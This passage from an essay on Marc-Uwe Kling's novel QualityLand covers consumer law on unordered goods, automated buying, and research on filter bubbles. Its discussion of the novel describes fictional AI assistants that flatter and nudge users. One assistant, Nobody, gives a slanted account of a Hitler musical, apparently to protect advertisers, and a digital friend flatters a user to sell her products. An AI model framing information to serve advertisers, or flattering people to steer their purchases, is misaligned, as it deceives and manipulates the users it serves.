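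The likeness to TheShop is easy to see, but neither Rassidakis nor Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg mentions the patent. In his review of the English edition, Robert Goodman compares the novel's drone deliveries with another work of fiction, Rob Hart's *The Warehouse*.

### Unordered goods and automated buying

Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, people who receive goods they did not order do not have to pay for them, and their silence does not count as agreement. A separate directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders from demanding that people pay for such goods or return them. Orders mixed up by mistake are more awkward to deal with. In *Amazon liefert falsch*, Kopp (2025) describes a woman in Hamburg who ordered a beach chair from Amazon and received something else, and warns that such products are hard to send back.

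TheShop would argue that Peter did order the vibrator, because he joined OneKiss. That argument would probably fail too. Before a consumer places an online order that costs money, the seller must show the product's main features and total price, and the consumer must expressly accept the obligation to pay. When someone joins OneKiss, TheShop cannot show them the prices of products its system has not yet chosen.

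In January 2019, the Higher Regional Court in Munich applied these rules to a much simpler device, Amazon's Dash Button. This small plastic button ordered one product, such as washing powder, with a single press. The court ruled against it because customers did not see the product and the price immediately before they pressed. Amazon stopped selling the buttons that year.

Even after a valid online order, consumers in the EU normally have fourteen days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason, so Peter would not have to prove anything about his wishes. He might still be unable to withdraw, because the right does not cover sealed goods that are unsuitable for return on hygiene grounds once the buyer has broken the seal. The drone urges customers to unpack everything at once, which could benefit TheShop by ending their right to return such goods.

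Some automated buying was ordinary by 2025. Printers on an ink subscription ordered new cartridges when ink ran low, and Amazon sent subscribers regular supplies of coffee or nappies. The American company Stitch Fix came closer to OneKiss. It used algorithms and human stylists to choose clothes, and customers paid for what they kept and returned the rest. The returns gave Stitch Fix information about customers' preferences that TheShop refuses to collect.

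AI systems also began to handle the purchase itself. In September 2025 OpenAI let American users of ChatGPT buy from some shops within a conversation, though they had to confirm each order. In November Amazon announced that its assistant Rufus could buy a product automatically once it fell to a price the customer had set. As with OneKiss, the customer consents first and the purchase follows later, but with Rufus she has named the product and the price. These services automated buying, but the customer still decided what she wanted or could return a wrong guess.

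### Whether Peter's resistance achieves anything

Peter has neither a right of withdrawal nor a consumer organisation to help him, as Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg points out. He takes his complaint to television instead. Kiki and his machines get him onto the country's most popular talk show, where he hopes to confront Henryk Engineer, but Engineer is not there. Peter tells the audience that he wants to control the algorithms and not the other way round. He also calls for correctable profiles and transparent algorithms, which he later requests from John of Us as well. Within a day he has over a million followers and has risen four levels, and people everywhere are talking about "Peter's problem".

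The education scholar Phillip Knobloch, whom Rassidakis quotes, thinks Peter's resistance makes some contribution to democratic education in QualityLand. Rassidakis finds this unconvincing because the citizens are so superficial and easily influenced. Knobloch has a point, because people now have a name for a problem they might each have put down to bad luck, and they can hardly demand the right to correct their profiles before they know that profiles can be wrong. But the novel gives little sign that they go on to demand that right.

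Rassidakis reports a harsher view from Klüppel (2022), who argues in *Marc-Uwe Kling's QualityLand* that Peter's rise confirms the power of the system. The four levels are good evidence for this. Friends and social connections are among RateMe's categories, so a man who becomes popular by attacking the system can rise in it without any change to RateMe. Klüppel also thinks that the vibrator, as the cause and later the symbol of the revolt, makes the gesture of resistance ironic.

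The ending can also be read more practically. John of Us corrects Peter's profile as soon as Peter asks, and Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg takes the android to stand for politics, which could regulate profiles and algorithms. It concedes that this solves Peter's problem without changing the existing system. This is not an encouraging model of regulation, since one citizen has his profile corrected by meeting the president, while everyone else's stays the same.

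Rassidakis places her hope in Peter and Kiki's household of defective machines. She contrasts these machines with the Crakers, the humanoids in Margaret Atwood's *MaddAddam* trilogy, whose makers designed them to be perfect. Kling's machines have human weaknesses, which makes it easier to imagine living with them. In the sequel, the moral dilemmas that Peter's machine patients bring to therapy all come from living with imperfect people, so the question becomes how to protect machines from humans. The plot supports her reading, because Peter was sparing machines before the parcel came and still cares for them after his fame has achieved so little. But he has to hide them under his shop, where they can't help anyone else with a false profile.

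## How assistants and personalised feeds shape what people see

When the novel begins, Peter is sitting at a table with his friends, but he first speaks to Nobody, his digital assistant, to say that he has no appetite left. Peter chose the name because he often feels that nobody is there for him, and Kling uses it for a series of double meanings: Nobody listens to Peter, Nobody makes decisions for him, and he even imagines that Nobody likes him. As Kelsch points out, the assistant is the only one who helps Peter and pays attention to him at this stage.

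The digital assistant Nobody belongs to WIN, a former search engine. People once had to type their questions into WIN and later had to speak them, but by Peter's time both seem a nuisance. WIN now works out what he wants to know and sends him the relevant information without being asked. He hears it through an earworm, a maggot-sized robot that crawls into the ear canal and anchors itself to a blood vessel near the eardrum, from which it draws its energy. Four tugs on the earlobe bring it out, but most people see no reason to remove it and wear it day and night.

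Peter's digital assistant, Nobody, picked the restaurant from the calculated preferences of the whole group and ordered his burger. The napkins promise the best recycled-meat burgers in QualityCity, but Peter leaves more than half of his. Kling suggests that the restaurant may have had to suit Peter's bank balance as well as his taste. Peter sees only the result, so he can't tell whether WIN misjudged what he likes or correctly judged what he can afford. The assistant also found his friends for him. He likes them, but they sometimes put him in a bad mood, and he doesn't know why.

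On Peter's way home, his digital assistant, Nobody, warns him that four youths with convictions for violence are standing at the next crossroads and recommends a detour. Peter says they may have set up a stall to sell homemade lemonade. Nobody calls this unlikely and starts to state the probability, but Peter gives in and takes the detour. The advice may well be sensible, but Peter never sees the four youths and knows only their criminal record.

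Nobody also supplies Peter with opinions, most clearly when he takes Sandra to the musical about Hitler. The couple have linked their assistants so that both people can hear both assistants. When Sandra asks what the musical is about, Nobody calls it a tragic love story between two controversial historical figures. Sandra's assistant, made by a different company, objects that "controversial" is a gross understatement and suspects Nobody of trying not to scare off far-right advertisers. Nobody replies that there are many opinions and that no one can say objectively which is right. Peter orders both assistants to be quiet, but when Sandra asks him again, he repeats Nobody's description word for word.

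Filtering can't explain this, because Peter has just heard the objection. He has two descriptions and uses the one his own assistant gave him, perhaps because it is less troublesome. He also knows too little to judge between them. When the android at the door explains that people used to say "Sieg Heil" as a greeting, he and Sandra politely say it back.

### News, friends and songs made to fit

Rassidakis observes that Kling's characters can believe conspiracy theories, be hostile to foreigners or fear technology without anyone around them questioning it, because news and adverts differ from person to person. One online comment in the sequel is that there have always been nice days and nasty ones, that the earth is a cube, and that criminal foreigners are to blame for everything. In the first novel, Peter's date Melissa writes comments for money, so readers who find their prejudices confirmed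 online may be agreeing with someone who doesn't share them. She says right-wing comments are quicker to write because she needn't bother with spelling, grammar, facts or logic.

People who want more agreement can have a personal digital friend, a simulated companion who shares exactly their tastes and opinions and laughs at all their jokes. One of these friends, Ken, tells a woman named Denise that her dress looks wonderful and then mentions a little jacket he has seen in a maternity shop. Kelsch classes this as nudging, which steers people's choices without forbidding any. The head of the advertising agency that renamed the country goes further and asks for eight billion campaigns, one for each person on earth.

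Other services alter the works themselves. One rewrites classic novels to suit the reader, so that Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* becomes much more sexually explicit and Franz Kafka's *The Trial* becomes a plain thriller with no loose ends. In the sequel, listeners can change the lyrics of songs they love to suit them better and have their favourite singers perform the new words. Another feature replaces former lovers in private photographs with the current one. These services go further than a news feed, which selects from existing articles, because readers may still find elsewhere what a feed leaves out. A reader who knows only her own version of *The Trial* has no reason to suspect that Kafka left any questions open.

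Peter complains on the talk show that his past determines what the companies will offer him in future, and that their algorithms put a bubble around each person and pump in more and more of the same.

Kling also includes a character who shuts out opposing views without the help of a filter bubble. Martyn, a backbencher, regularly hears the opposition's speeches in the chamber, but he boos them and applauds his own leaders, smiling contentedly, without listening to either. When a schoolgirl on his tour makes a critical remark, he starts composing a zero-star review of her in his head.

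### A novel with adverts and updates

The book imitates the services it describes. Its dedication, "Für dich" ("for you"), sounds personal but is the same in every copy. The 2019 German paperback includes version notes signed by the electronic poet Calliope 7.3. According to the notes, version 2.4 closes a large gap in the logic of chapter 2, replaces a faulty punchline in chapter 7 and personalises the newsfeed. Readers are also told that they can now repeat difficult passages by turning back the pages.

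Calliope turns out to be the narrator. Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg notes that she knows everything except what happens while Peter and Kiki drive to Henryk Engineer's house, because Peter has switched off his assistant, Nobody. Readers therefore depend on the assistant for some of their information, just as Peter does.

Adverts and news items interrupt the story. One advert, between the first two chapters, promotes lumps of equal parts fat, salt and sugar. It warns that they can lead to a slow and painful death, but adds that they are "soooo tasty". The celebrity chef who is running for president owns the manufacturer. In the next chapter, he appears in parliament as defence minister and argues for arms exports.

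These inserts differ between the light and dark German editions, though even the page numbers are the same. Kelsch compares one pair, in which the light edition advertises a household robot with the slogan that the sorcerer's apprentice has arrived, while the dark edition has a headline promising an interview with the killer robot's father. Rassidakis interprets the two editions as showing that different newsfeeds encourage an optimistic or a pessimistic view of the world. Readers of the two editions can come away with different impressions of how dangerous the novel's robots are, and they might not find out why unless they compared copies.

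This is a fairly mild imitation of personalisation, though, because readers can see the colour of the cover and choose it themselves. That is closer to picking a newspaper than to receiving a feed. The paperback's copyright page jokes about the difference, explaining that to change the book's contents, the publisher would have to hire people to break into your home at night, creep up to your bookshelf and cross things out with felt-tip pens.

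### How voluntary it is

Rassidakis's point that nobody uses force in QualityLand also applies to information. Tailored news and products, rather than a state censor, keep people from informing themselves and forming their own opinions, and people accept both voluntarily. They even use selfie drones that film them constantly, supposedly for their own safety.

Kelsch is less sure that people accept all this freely. No law requires anyone to wear an earworm, but people without one are at a disadvantage, much like someone with an old mobile phone among smartphone users. People who withhold data risk a lower level. The social network Everybody even creates profiles for people who have never signed up, using whatever it finds about them online.

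The self-driving car in the first chapter supports Kelsch. It stops well short of Peter's home and asks him to get out, because new insurance guidelines class his district as too dangerous for a car of its quality. Peter knows nothing about this, but the car reminds him that he received the new terms and conditions 51.2 minutes ago and agreed to them. It adds that he can walk the rest in 25.6 minutes. Nobody forced him to agree, but he hadn't read the terms, so his consent is weak evidence of what he wanted. The word "voluntary" is accurate for the selfie drone, but it somewhat overstates how freely Peter accepted the car's terms.

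Kelsch comes to a similar conclusion about freedom of choice, using the philosopher Beate Rössler's definition of privacy, which includes being able to make decisions without unwanted interference. People in QualityLand still have this freedom in principle but hardly use it, because algorithms suggest even which candidate to vote for, and anyone who chooses differently comes under pressure to justify it. The bubbles make this worse, because people can hardly choose a way of life they never see. Kelsch reads the main plot as Peter's struggle for the power to decide, which he loses.

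He may lose the struggle, but he votes in a way that John of Us had not predicted, so the freedom still exists for someone who uses it. Kelsch himself notices another gap in the system, which is that Peter meets Kiki by chance rather than through an algorithm. Much of the plot depends on that meeting.

### The filter bubble and the evidence

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011. Kelsch relies on Pariser's account but doubts that bubbles will ever form on the scale Kling describes. He is more interested in the image's appeal, which he reads as a sign that people fear isolation and the loss of solidarity. This reading would hold even if the bubbles did not exist.

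Whether filter bubbles exist depends on what the term means. People who worry about them may believe that feeds narrow what users see, change users' attitudes, or decide what users believe. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

On the narrowing of what people see, Rassidakis cites a 2016 study by Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao, who examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Readers who reached articles through social networks and search engines were further apart politically, but these routes also brought them more material from the side they liked less. Most news reading involved neither route, because people went directly to the home pages of their favourite outlets, roughly as a reader of QualityLand picks the light or the dark edition. The data is from 2013, so the study describes an older internet.

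Later research found that people's feeds contain a good deal of like-minded material but do not shut out everything else. During the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook on an experiment with 23,377 users. About half of what a typical user saw came from politically like-minded sources, and the researchers cut this material by about a third for some of the users. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that the cut did not produce the expected fall in polarised or extreme attitudes. A parallel experiment that reduced reshared posts had no effect on polarised opinions either.

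Personalisation may do more harm when combined with rewards for engagement (clicks, likes and comments). In a controlled experiment described in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), the two together polarised the audience and increased the consumption of ideologically extreme material. The artificial setting made it easier to isolate the cause but harder to estimate the size of the effect on a real platform.

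Experiments on real feeds have since changed attitudes slightly. They measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published a ten-day experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. Moving these posts down warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two degrees on a scale of 100, and moving them up cooled those feelings by a similar amount.

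*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for six months around the 2024 US election. Its 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. A control group of 2,729 kept their normal feeds, and the others received one of five alternatives. Two of these ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of the two also ranked insults and outrage lower. The third showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, the fourth favoured political posts likely to interest both sides, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

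On average, the five new feeds reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. For someone who had rated their own party at 80 and the other at 30, the gap would have fallen from 50 to 48.5. Stray and colleagues note that the gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long term, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. They plausibly expect a larger effect if platforms made such changes themselves, since the extension could not reach people's phones, but this has not been tested.

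The claim that feeds decide what people believe has the weakest support. The same experiment changed participants' feeds for half a year, and its surveys found no effect on news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence.

None of these experiments reproduces Peter's situation. The participants still had friends, television and other websites that the researchers had not altered, whereas in QualityLand algorithms also choose people's friends and partners. According to *Opinion dynamics*, experiments that combine laboratory control with realistic settings found that people became more extreme and more hostile to the other side after talking in like-minded groups, and less hostile after talking in mixed ones. If Kling's bubble is dangerous, the friends Nobody found for Peter probably contribute more to the danger than his newsfeed does.

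### Whether comedy weakens the warning

The humour in QualityLand may weaken its warning about all this, because readers who are laughing may not worry. Rassidakis cites the scholar Monika Socha, who lists ways of making something harmful seem harmless, such as exaggerating it, leaving out its causes, or moving it to a distant time or place. Kling does all of these, but Rassidakis thinks the distance is a trick, because the book keeps connecting its world to the reader's. Its adverts address the reader as a customer, a real website promotes the invented products, and the cover of the sequel claims that "Marc-Uwe Kling" is the code name of an artificial intelligence created by the Americans. She writes that our own reality eventually reminds us of QualityLand, and that the laughter leads us to examine how we live.

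Kelsch is one of the critics who call the novel a warning despite its exaggeration, but he finds its view one-sided. He describes the book as a kind of best-of collection of dystopias about technology, which suggests that readers will already know many of its dangers. Rassidakis quotes a stronger objection in her footnotes, from the literary scholar Karlheinz Stierle. He thought that the fright of recognising themselves in a comic figure usually gives people one more reason to laugh off the likeness as mere play. Rassidakis expects the opposite result from the same moment of recognition, but neither offers evidence from actual readers.

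Whether readers laugh a joke off or recognise themselves in it probably differs from joke to joke. In the sequel, Sandra curses climate change for coming out of nowhere and thinks that people would surely have reacted in time if someone had warned them. Readers can take this as a joke about Sandra's stupidity or notice that they were warned too. The advert for lumps of fat, salt and sugar is easier to laugh off, since nobody sells quite that. Peter's walk home from the car is harder to dismiss, because Kling has hardly exaggerated it and most of his readers have agreed to terms and conditions they never opened.
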